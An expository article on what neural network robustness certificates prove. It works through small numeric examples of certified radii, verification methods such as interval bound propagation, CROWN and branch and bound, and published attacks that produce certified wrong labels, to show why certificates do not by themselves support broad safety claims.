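# What neural network certificates prove and how far that supports the safety claims made for them

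## What a robustness certificate is and what is claimed for it

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output stays the same, or stays within stated bounds, for every input in a stated set. Usually the set is one image together with all slightly altered copies of it, and the output is the label the network gives the image. These proofs come from researchers in machine learning and in formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs. Both groups tend to introduce their work by describing dangers, such as a car that misreads a road sign or a program that misreads a medical scan. A safety claim is a statement about harm or security in use that is based on a certificate. It can be false even when the proof is correct, because it may concern inputs, programs or situations that the proof doesn't cover.

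### Scores, margins and small changes

A neural network classifier takes an input, computes a score for every class in a fixed list, and returns the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest.

Suppose an image has four grey pixels with values 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A simple classifier chooses between two classes, A and B, and its score for A minus its score for B is −x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄, where x₁ to x₄ are the pixel values in order. For this image, the difference is −0.2 + 1.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.5, so the classifier answers A with a margin of 1.5.

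Now suppose someone tampers with the image slightly. The size of the change is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε = 0.1 contains every image in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.1, though all four may change at once. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 allows one pixel to change by 0.1 if the others stay the same, or all four to change by 0.05 each.

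In the worst case inside the ℓ∞ ball, the first and fourth pixels go up by 0.1, the second and third go down by 0.1, and the margin falls by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 1.0 everywhere in the ball. This calculation is a certificate, a proof that the answer is A for all of the infinitely many images in the ball. The same arithmetic gives the certified radius, the size of ball within which the prediction provably cannot change. For this image, the guarantee holds for any ε below 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.3. In the ℓ2 norm the limit is about 0.57. Neither number is better, since the two norms measure distance differently.

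Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, start from this same bound for linear classifiers and then explain why real networks are harder. With hidden layers between pixels and scores, one can no longer read the worst direction directly from the weights, and computing the exact worst case is intractable in general. Robustness still depends only on the sign of the worst-case difference between scores in the ball, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) expresses in symbols.

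When a small change does flip the answer, the altered input is called an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a famous one, in which faint noise added to a photograph of a panda made the network label it a gibbon. The noise used ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The paper's explanation is that many small changes add up, as in the four-pixel image, where four changes of 0.1 together caused a drop of 0.5. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the total effect grows as ε × m × n, so it can be large for a photograph, which has many inputs. Networks can also make these errors with high confidence. On handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%.

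A threat model specifies what an attacker, or the environment, can do to the input. It usually also specifies what the attacker knows, which in the white-box setting is everything about the network. Norm balls became the standard threat model largely for convenience. Raghunathan and colleagues say that "imperceptible" is difficult to define formally and that the ℓ∞ ball is a commonly used proxy. Other threats are visible. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) shows the panda next to a stop sign with stickers that any driver can see but that leave the sign readable.

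### Why researchers wanted proofs

The designers of the first defences tested them against known attacks, found that most of the attacks failed, and published the results. Other researchers then developed better attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020.

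In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the network's error fastest. Seven of the nine defences had, deliberately or accidentally, made the gradient unusable by adding a step with no usable slope, a random step, or a computation so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks then failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Athalye and colleagues replaced the step with a smooth approximation, or averaged over the randomness, and broke six defences completely and one partially. They used only perturbation sizes that the designers had claimed their defences could withstand.

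*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Such cases are still appearing. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that add decoy classes to the network. Standard attack programs count any class other than the true one as a success, so their search ends in a decoy class, which does the defender no harm, and the defence scores as more robust than it is.

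Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one attack that works, whereas a defender has to show that none exists, which no list of failed attacks can do. A defence can still be effective without such proof. Adversarial training, which feeds the network adversarial examples while it learns, held up under their scrutiny, and the network still classified 47% of small colour photographs correctly at ε = 0.031. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes being robust from being provably robust. A network can be hard to deceive without offering any means of proving it, and a linear classifier is trivial to certify even if its margins are so thin that the certificates are nearly worthless.

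Raghunathan and colleagues wanted to end this "arms race", so they computed an upper limit on the damage any attack could do, rather than measuring the damage done by the best known attack. Their network for handwritten digits had a single hidden layer and misread 4.2% of unaltered test images. The certificate showed that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push the error above 35%. The network is tiny and the guarantee weak by today's standards, but the guarantee covers even attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet. Later that year, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, described certified defences as provably robust against all attackers "in some family". The proof does not cover attackers outside that family.

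### Verifiers and the three accuracies

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network or to find a counterexample. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three possible answers from a verifier: proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. A safety claim requires soundness, because an unsound verifier can issue false certificates. Incompleteness is less serious, since it only leaves some robust images without a certificate. The scoring rules of the yearly verifier competition reflect this difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown", and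 a penalty of 150 points for a wrong answer.

Completeness is expensive. For ordinary networks the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids enormous running times in the worst case. Hence the variety of approaches:

- Complete verification answers each question exactly, with constraint solvers or with branch-and-bound, which keeps splitting a hard problem into easier ones.
- Bound propagation carries ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer; its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron.
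- Convex relaxation swaps the exact problem for an easier one whose answer errs on the pessimistic side.
- Lipschitz-bounded networks have a known Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the scores can change per unit of change in the input, so the margin converts directly into a radius.
- Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input by majority vote, and its certificate holds with a stated confidence, for the voting classifier.

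Papers summarize the results as a few percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a fixed set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which the method provides a certificate at a stated radius.

Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly, the attacks fail on 70 of those, and a sound verifier certifies 55. Between 55 and 70 of the images are then truly robust, and 15 are undecided. A better verifier may raise the lower figure. A better attack may lower the upper one, which is why Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, say that empirical robust accuracy depends on when it was measured.

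Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but a wrong answer can also be certified. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes stability, not correctness. If a network labels a malignant scan as healthy with a wide margin, a certificate for that scan proves that the network will make the same mistake on every nearby scan.

### How papers introduce their certificates

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) opens with applications in which failure can kill people, namely Tesla's Autopilot, aircraft collision avoidance, the monitoring of nuclear reactors and approved medical devices. Le and Cao trained small networks on two tasks, reading handwritten digits and spotting frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, and reduced the Mars pictures to 28 by 28 grey pixels. They then tried to verify each network on ℓ∞ balls around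 100 images, with radii no larger than 0.008. Papers in this field usually open with such applications, and this one does so even though it warns how unreliable certified figures can be.

Work on randomized smoothing also uses real-world failures to motivate its certificates. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) opens by citing changes of viewpoint, changes of lighting and sensor noise as causes of safety-critical failures in autonomous driving, and then mentions subtle variations in medical images. The certificate is for an ℓ2 ball, and the test images are small pictures of clothing and everyday objects from four standard research collections. Sensor noise might plausibly fit in such a ball. A change of viewpoint moves every edge in the picture, and somebody would have to measure the distances to find out whether it fits. *RRISE* lists several limits of the method, including its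 start-up overhead and its reliance on deployment inputs resembling the calibration data, but does not discuss whether the changes in its opening paragraph fit in the certified ball.

Some papers make similar claims about medicine. *CalCErt* (2026) calls certified robustness an important step toward safe and reliable clinical deployment. The guarantee is that predictions stay stable under bounded perturbations. *FocusBranch* (2026) claims great potential for protecting medical imaging, autonomous driving and security screening, based on a proof that the label stays the same when a limited number of pixels change.

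None of these sentences is false. "Great potential to help" is a modest claim, and a first paragraph is meant to explain why a problem is interesting, not to state a theorem. There is also a serious argument that norm balls deserve the attention. Mangal and colleagues treat robustness inside them as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, because a network that changes its answer in response to noise no human can see has failed a very easy test. On that view, the certificate is necessary but not sufficient. The risk is that a reader will combine the danger described in the first paragraph with the percentage in the results and infer a claim that the paper never proved.

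A certificate can cover the same kind of change as the danger that motivates it. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) begins with small printed stickers on or near signs, and the method it builds on certifies that no patch of a given size can change the prediction.

### Seven questions for a safety claim

A supplier might say that a sign-reading network is "certified robust" and that tampering with signs is therefore no longer a concern. Anyone judging that claim needs answers to the following questions, roughly in this order, because a bad answer to an early question makes the later questions pointless.

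1. What did they prove? The answer should be a full sentence that names the network, the property and the set of inputs. "The label does not change" and "the label is right" are different properties.
2. How did they get the bound? A deterministic calculation is only as good as its most optimistic step. A certificate from noisy voting rests on sampling, and carries a probability of being wrong.
3. For how many inputs? Each norm-ball certificate belongs to one image. A certified accuracy of 60% leaves 40% of the test images without a certified correct answer, and the signs that a car passes tomorrow are not in the test set at all.
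4. Against which changes? Here the judge compares the perturbation set, meaning the changed inputs that the certificate covers, with the tampering that the supplier mentioned.
5. For which program? Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real-number arithmetic, whereas the network that runs on a chip rounds at every step.
6. In which system? A car also has a camera, a map, brakes and perhaps a driver, and a stable label can still lead to a crash if the rest of the system handles it badly.
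7. In what words? "For 60% of our test images, no change of up to 0.01 per pixel alters the correct label" might be perfectly true of the supplier's network. "Safe against tampering" is a different claim, and needs evidence of its own.

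## Writing out what has been proved

A phrase such as "certified at ε = 0.1" leaves out most of what was proved. For the classifier of four-pixel grey images, the full statement is that, with weights −1, 2, 1 and −1, it answers A for every image whose first pixel is between 0.1 and 0.3, second between 0.7 and 0.9, third between 0.4 and 0.6, and fourth between 0.3 and 0.5. The proof doesn't cover other images or a classifier with slightly different weights, and it doesn't establish whether A is the right answer.

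### The statement and its quantifiers

Mangal and colleagues give the general form for a network F, an input x and a radius ε:

∀x′ ∈ X: ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x′) = F(x)

The network gives every possible input x′ within distance ε of x the same class as x.

The sign ∀, "for every", applies only to x′. The network, the input x, the norm and ε are fixed, so a retrained network or a different image needs a new proof. Robustness cannot be proved for every possible image x unless the classifier gives all images the same label. A classifier that uses at least two labels has a boundary between them, and a tiny change to an image right beside that boundary can change its label.

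Brau and colleagues distinguish two ways of setting the radius in the statement. A verifier takes the network, the input and a radius, and tries to prove the statement for that radius. A certifiable classifier comes with a program that takes only the input and returns a radius for which the statement holds. "Certified at 0.1" usually means somebody chose 0.1 in advance for all images, while "certified radius 0.1" is a result for one image.

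### Training, testing and use

Engineers compute certificates at three stages in a network's lifecycle, and Mangal and colleagues point out that "certified defence" can refer to certification at any of these stages.

Certified training typically computes bounds on the worst case around each training image and adjusts the weights to improve those bounds. The resulting network is easier to certify, but training doesn't produce a certificate for it, because the weights change after each round of bounds. Many certified training methods don't compute sound bounds during training and instead rely on shortcuts that make the network easier to certify later.

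After training, engineers can run a certifier on a set of labelled test images and report the certified accuracy. Speed matters less at this stage, and some tools are slow. Mangal and colleagues cite results from the 2021 verifier competition in which the best tools took as much as five minutes per image to finish up to 80% of the cases on a small network.

Each certificate from such a run covers only the ball around one test image. Two photographs of the same sign taken a second apart can easily differ by more than 0.01 in thousands of pixels, so a car's next photograph of a stop sign will normally lie outside every certified ball. Engineers can use the test images as a sample to estimate how often the network could be certified on similar images, but that estimate doesn't certify any of them.

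The system must compute a certificate for the next stop sign when the picture arrives. It then returns the label if the certifier succeeds, and otherwise declines to answer or passes the picture to a human. This requires a fast certifier. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe a program that computes Lipschitz bounds once, in advance, and reuses them to check each output of the network against a chosen ε. Randomized smoothing is much slower. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, say it takes about 2,000 runs of the network per image.

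Their cheaper substitute changes the statement itself. They tune a quick test on unlabelled sample images so that, on average over future inputs, at most a chosen share pass the test although an attacker has changed their label. They set the share at 5% and tried the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The quick test approved 56% of the photographs, where full smoothing certified 70%, and it needed one run of the network instead of 1,950. (Choosing the label takes another 50 runs with either method.)

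The guarantee here is an average over future inputs. It no longer covers every change to a given input, so it doesn't hold for any particular image, class or group of images. The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, whether approved or not. Since only 56% were approved, about 9% of those could have a changed label without exceeding the limit, although the measured error was only 2.29% of all inputs. That may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but a supplier should disclose that the guarantee is only an average, because a buyer will probably read "certified" as a promise about each picture.

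### Stable and correct

A classifier that labels every picture "stop sign" is useless, yet a sound certifier can certify it on every image at every radius because its label never changes. On a test set with ten equally common classes, 100% of the images would have a certificate, but certified accuracy would be 10% because it counts only images that are also labeled correctly.

Working networks show the same gap on a smaller scale. In the ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, full smoothing certified 70.06% of the photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, but the certified accuracy was 56.08%. About 14% of the photographs, or one in five of those certified, therefore had a certificate for a wrong label, even without an attack.

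Proving correctness would require a formal rule that gives the right label for every image in the ball, and engineers with such a rule would have little need for the network. Brau and colleagues note that the system would need access to the true label during use, and that no current approach is close to providing this.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares the definitions of failure that researchers have used instead. They differ in what one has to know in order to check them:

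| An altered input x′ counts as a failure if | What one must know |
|---|---|
| the network's label for x′ differs from its label for x | the network |
| the network's label for x′ differs from the true label of x | the network and the true label of x |
| the network's label for x′ differs from the true label of x′ | the network and the true label of every input in the ball |

All three definitions agree when the network classifies x correctly and the true label is the same throughout the ball. Otherwise they can differ. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) prefers the strictest definition, which uses the true label of x′, because a perfect classifier fails the test that uses the true label of x whenever the true label changes inside the ball.

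The choice also affects published radii. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) defines the radius as the distance to the nearest input that the network does not assign to the true class of x. A misclassified image therefore has a radius of zero, whereas it can have a large one under the definition of Mangal and colleagues. Both conventions are reasonable on a labelled test set. In traffic, images have no labels, so only the definition based on the network's own answer can be used, and a large radius does not show that the answer is right.

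### What a certificate implies about an altered input

The same gap matters when somebody attacks the network. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security, partly because of what they call "the paradox of detection without distinction". They explain that a certificate may belong to the correct class or to a wrong one. It may therefore mark out a safe distance around a clean image or around one that an attacker has already altered, and nobody can tell which from the certificate alone.

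Mangal and colleagues prove that if a system that certifies inputs during use returns a label instead of declining, the input is not an adversarial example. Here that means only that the attacker has not changed the label. The certificate guarantees that the network gives the same label to every input within ε of the received input x′. The attacker could move the original by at most ε, so the original is one of those inputs and gets the same label as x′. If the network mislabeled the original, it gives x′ the same wrong label, and that label is certified.

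The argument and the theorem are compatible. Suppose the network classifies a clean image x correctly, and a sound certifier issues a certificate with radius r for a wrong class at an altered version x′. The network then assigns that wrong class to every image within r of x′. Since it classifies x correctly, the attacker must have changed the image by more than r.

For example, the four-pixel classifier gives the clean image (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4) label A, and the certificate holds for any ε below 0.3. Suppose an attacker moves every pixel by 0.4 in the worst direction, which gives (0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0.8). The score difference is now −0.6 + 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the classifier labels the new image B with a margin of 0.5, and a certificate for B holds for any ε below 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1. Two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, because an image in both would have two labels. The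 distance between their centres is therefore at least the sum of their radii. Here that minimum is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is exactly the size of the attacker's change.

If a received image has a certificate at ε, therefore, either the original had the same label or somebody changed it by more than ε. Mangal and colleagues assume the larger change does not happen, while *Position* does not rule it out. They disagree about how much an attacker might change an image, and no verifier can settle that because it has only the received image to work from.

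The argument also relies on symmetry. With a norm ball, if x′ is within ε of x, then x is within ε of x′. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that other kinds of change lack this property. If an attacker inserts words into a text, recovering the original means deleting them, so a certificate for the received text has to cover deletions, not just further insertions.

Mangal and colleagues also prove a theorem about test sets, which gives the best reason to treat certified accuracy as more than a score. They assume that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, and that the true label stays fixed within ε of every input that can occur. Under those conditions, certified accuracy at ε is a lower bound on the network's accuracy against any attacker who moves each input by at most ε. If an image counts towards certified accuracy, the network classifies it correctly, and no move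 of at most ε changes the network's answer. The true label doesn't change either, by assumption, so the answer is still correct after the attack. Accuracy under attack is therefore at least the share of such images in the test set.

The theorem is about certified accuracy over the whole population of images, but engineers measure it on a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, connects the two. Suppose 1,000 test images are a random sample of those the network will process in use, and that on 60% of them the certifier succeeds and the network's label is correct. Then certified accuracy over the population is at least 56%, with 95% confidence. Certified accuracy is also an average, so if half the images are taken by day and half at night, 60% overall could be 90% by day and 30% at night.

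Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in standard image collections lie far enough apart for the labels to stay fixed. However, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies small changes that alter the true label but not the model's prediction.

### Spoofed certificates

An attacker who ignores ε can try to get a wrong label certified. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) were the first to test this, in *Breaking certified defenses*, and they called the result a spoofed certificate. They looked for changes that are large in norm but hard to notice, such as smooth shifts in brightness, and that move the image far inside the region the network assigns to a wrong class.

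On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, randomized smoothing gave the altered images larger certified radii on average than the natural ones at all four noise levels. At a noise level of 0.5, the average was 0.65 for the altered images and 0.47 for the natural ones. The attack was less successful on ImageNet, where the averages were nearly equal at the lowest noise level and the altered images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher levels (0.38 against 0.61, and 0.64 against 1.04). Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to save computing time, so a fuller search might have produced larger radii.

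They also attacked networks with deterministic certificates from interval bounds. At ε = 8/255, nine small networks correctly labelled and certified 28% of natural CIFAR-10 images on average, and mislabelled but certified 33% of the altered ones. If a system used these networks, trusted certified images and sent the rest to a human, an attacker's images would have passed the check with the wrong label more often than natural images passed it with the right one.

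The changes in that study were large. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) tested whether smaller changes could also produce certified wrong labels. For each combination of network and noise level, they took 100 ImageNet photographs that the smoothed network classified correctly and certified, and changed only the parts of each picture that matter most to the network. In one example, the original had a certified radius of 0.40. An ℓ2 change of length 4 produced a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23, whereas the 2020 method needed a change of length 13.28 for a radius of 1.14. The change of length 4 was still more than twice the minimum possible, 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63, because certified balls with different labels cannot overlap.

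Many changes that a person would miss lie outside the certified ball. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such networks, contains about 150,000 colour values. Spread evenly over all of them, a change of length 4, more than three times the certified radius of 1.23, comes to about 0.01 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, or between two and three steps of an 8-bit image file. A change of length 1.23 comes to less than one step.

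At the lowest noise level, the new attack misled three networks voting together on nearly all the photographs, while the older attack misled them on about 40%. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, the new attack succeeded over 80% of the time and the older one just over 20%. Both attacks did worse on this harder task when the defence used more noise. The strongest defence, which cleans up the noisy copies with an image-generating model before classifying them, still failed in 30% to 100% of cases, depending on the noise level and how large a change the attacker could make.

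Vo and colleagues also showed people pairs of altered images, one made by the new method and one by the older attack. People picked the new method's image as the more natural one in 58% to 74% of choices. This comparison does not measure how many people would notice the change in an image shown alone.

Some attacks that failed to obtain a certificate still made the network decline to answer. When the attacker aimed for one particular label with a change of length 2, a single network at the middle noise level declined on 84% of the photographs. That may be enough for an attacker if declining makes a car brake or requires a human to step in. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that a failed check carries no guarantee and that an attacker can provoke failures to make the system less useful.

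Neither study found a false certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues write that the certificate is "still technically correct" because the change was larger than ε, and Vo and colleagues agree. The problem is how people describe certificates. Ghiasi and colleagues themselves introduce certified classifiers as offering "a rigorous guarantee that the input is not adversarially manipulated". That claim is false as written, and their experiments include counterexamples. It would be a theorem with the words "by at most ε in this norm, so as to change the label" added.

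### Attacks guided by certificates

Certificates can also help an attacker search for adversarial examples. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Et Tu Certifications* that if no adversarial example lies within 0.5 of an image, the search can skip that region. Once the attacker has found an altered image that the model mislabels, the certificate for that image shows how far the attacker can move it back towards the original while keeping the wrong label, which makes the change smaller and harder to detect.

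Cullen and colleagues report that this method produced the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, and cut the median size of the change by more than 10%. Their main experiments attacked smoothed classifiers. The strongest competitor was projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the gradient in small steps. *Et Tu Certifications* counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, and with a noise level of 0.5 the results were as follows:

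| Images | Success rate, guided | Success rate, PGD | Median ℓ2 change, guided | Median ℓ2 change, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |

In the ImageNet row, the guided attack nearly halved the median change, but it succeeded on far fewer images. The medians include only successes, so part of the improvement may come from failing on the hard images. The comparison is fairer for the digits and CIFAR-10, where the success rates are almost equal, and there the guided attack reduced the median change by about a tenth.

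The certificates remained valid here too. The median successful change was 56% longer than the certified radius on CIFAR-10 and 127% longer on ImageNet. Cullen and colleagues say that their attack does not compromise the certificate of any individual image, but they call the security "illusory" if the attacker knows the certificate. That goes too far, because knowing the radius helps an attacker who is willing to exceed it keep the change small, but does not help anyone change the label within it.

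Cullen and colleagues advise keeping certificates secret and releasing only the predicted label. Withholding the radius alone is not enough, because with smoothing an attacker can calculate it from the vote shares and the noise level, and even a guess at the noise level that is 50% too high can still help. Secrecy also does nothing against an attacker who has a copy of the network and can compute the certificates directly, which is the kind of attacker most certificates assume. It may make attacks harder for a weaker attacker, but Cullen and colleagues leave measuring how much harder to future work. A supplier who follows the advice can still publish the certified accuracy on a test set, because that figure does not reveal the radius for any picture the system receives in use.

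## Checking how a deterministic bound is computed

For the four-pixel classifier, one line of arithmetic gives the worst case. A network with hidden layers needs a longer calculation, and the available methods can disagree about the same network and the same image. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is big enough to show why:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), margin = h₁ − h₂ + 0.6

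ReLU, the most common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. The network classifies an input as A when the margin is positive and as B when it is negative. For the input (1, 0), both hidden neurons equal 1 and the margin is 0.6.

We can work out the exact answer by hand here. If each input can change by up to ε, with ε no larger than 0.5, then x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ cannot drop below 0. Both ReLUs therefore return their inputs unchanged, and the margin simplifies to (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 0.6 = 0.6 − 2x₂. The margin is lowest when x₂ = ε, where it equals 0.6 − 2ε, so the answer A holds for every ε below 0.30. At ε = 0.2, the lowest possible margin is 0.2.

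### Interval bound propagation

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes how interval bound propagation (IBP) carries ranges through a linear layer using the midpoint and half-width of each range. The midpoints go through the layer like an ordinary input. The half-widths go through with every weight replaced by its absolute value, because a change in any input could push the result either way. For a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the range. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

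With ε = 0.2, x₁ lies in [0.8, 1.2] and x₂ in [−0.2, 0.2]. The ranges of x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are both centered at 1 with half-width 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0.6, 1.4]. The lowest margin within these ranges is 0.6 − 1.4 + 0.6 = −0.2, so IBP fails to certify the input, although the true minimum is +0.2. The IBP bound for this input is 0.6 − 4ε, so IBP certifies it only for ε below 0.15, half the true limit.

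The bound is sound because the margin never falls below −0.2. It is loose because it combines values of h₁ and h₂ that cannot occur together, since h₁ is 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.8, and h₂ is 1.4 only when x₁ is 1.2. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a minimal example of the same imprecision. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x the range [−1, 1], though the difference is always 0.

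Gowal and colleagues avoid some of the looseness in the last layer by bounding the difference between two scores directly. Suppose the score for A is 2h and the score for B is h, with h between 0.6 and 1.4. The difference is h, so its direct lower bound is 0.6. Bounding each score separately and subtracting B's highest score from A's lowest gives a lower bound of 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2. Two correct IBP implementations can therefore compute different bounds for the same network, depending on which method they use.

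IBP results are easy to check because each range depends only on the ranges in the layer before. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a checker written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The checker recomputes every neuron's range without relying on any explanation from the program that produced the certificate. It accepts a stated range that is wider than the recomputed one, and rejects a narrower one unless it can prove that range separately.

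### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known version, CROWN, which bounds each activation function between two straight lines. CROWN substitutes these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the inputs, to get a lower bound on the margin that is a linear function of the inputs alone. The minimum of that function over a norm ball of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε times the size of its coefficients, measured by the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ ball and by their Euclidean length for an ℓ2 ball.

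For the input (1, 0) and ε = 0.2, both ReLUs receive only positive numbers, so both lines coincide with the function itself. Substituting the lines cancels x₁ and leaves 0.6 − 2x₂, as in the calculation by hand. The bound is therefore exactly 0.2, and CROWN certifies this input up to the true limit of ε = 0.30.

Bounding is harder when a neuron is unstable, meaning its input can be either negative or positive. If the input ranges from l to u, the graph of the ReLU has a corner inside the range, so no single line fits it. The line above the graph runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). The line below it can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. A common rule sets this slope to 1 if the range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise.

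This happens in the same network at the input (0.2, 0) with ε = 0.25. Since h₂ can exceed h₁ by at most 2 × 0.25, the true minimum of the margin is 0.1. Both neurons receive values between −0.3 and 0.7. The rule gives the lower line slope 1, so h₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂, and the upper line gives h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + x₂) + 0.21. The margin is therefore at least 0.39 + 0.3x₁ − 1.7x₂. This bound is −0.05 at x₁ = −0.05 and x₂ = 0.25, so the proof fails. If the lower line has slope 0.7 instead, the margin is at least 0.39 − 1.4x₂, which never falls below 0.04, so the proof succeeds.

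Verifiers can search for good slopes automatically. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verifier competition, improves its bounds by gradient ascent, according to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and colleagues found that choosing slopes freely, even by the simple rule, raised the certified bound by up to 26% compared with an earlier method that used the same slope above and below. Their method took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

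Better lines cannot remove the error entirely. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that convex relaxations remain incomplete even if they treat all the neurons of a layer jointly. In its example, the first layer can output (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1). A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, so one that includes (2, 0) and (0, 2) also includes their midpoint, (1, 1). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, where u₁ and u₂ are the first layer's outputs. This sum is at least 1 for every output that can occur, but 0 at (1, 1), so a relaxation that works layer by layer cannot prove a lower bound above 0. In other networks the error can be arbitrarily large.

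### Branch and bound

Splitting a problem into cases avoids the impossible midpoints. CROWN's slope rule failed to complete the proof for (0.2, 0) and ε = 0.25, but splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ completes it. If the sum is positive or zero, h₂ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, and the margin is at least 0.6 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. If the sum is negative, h₂ is 0 and the margin is at least 0.6. The two cases cover every input, so the margin never falls below 0.1, which is the exact minimum.

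Branch and bound automates this. The verifier first computes a quick bound. If that bound isn't positive, it picks an unstable neuron and computes separate bounds for the active case (positive input) and the inactive case (negative input). It drops every case whose bound is positive and splits the others again. If it finds an input with a negative margin, it stops and reports a counterexample. Once a case has no unstable neurons left, the network is a linear function there, and linear programming finds its exact minimum. Because the network has finitely many neurons, the procedure always ends with a proof or a counterexample, so it is complete.

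This argument depends on the bounding method. It doesn't work with IBP, which fails to certify the point (1, 0) with ε = 0.2 even though there are no unstable neurons to split. Splitting the inputs works in that case, because cutting the range of x₁ into quarters gives an IBP bound of 0.1 on each piece. The verifier PyRAT, which placed third in the 2025 competition, can split the inputs on small problems and the neurons on larger ones.

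It also matters which neuron the verifier splits. For (0.2, 0), if it splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂ instead, both cases still have negative bounds (−0.05 and −0.1) when each is calculated over the whole ball. The proof succeeds only if the verifier also applies each case's condition (x₁ ≥ x₂ or x₁ < x₂), which raises both bounds to 0.04. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to an efficient way of including such conditions.

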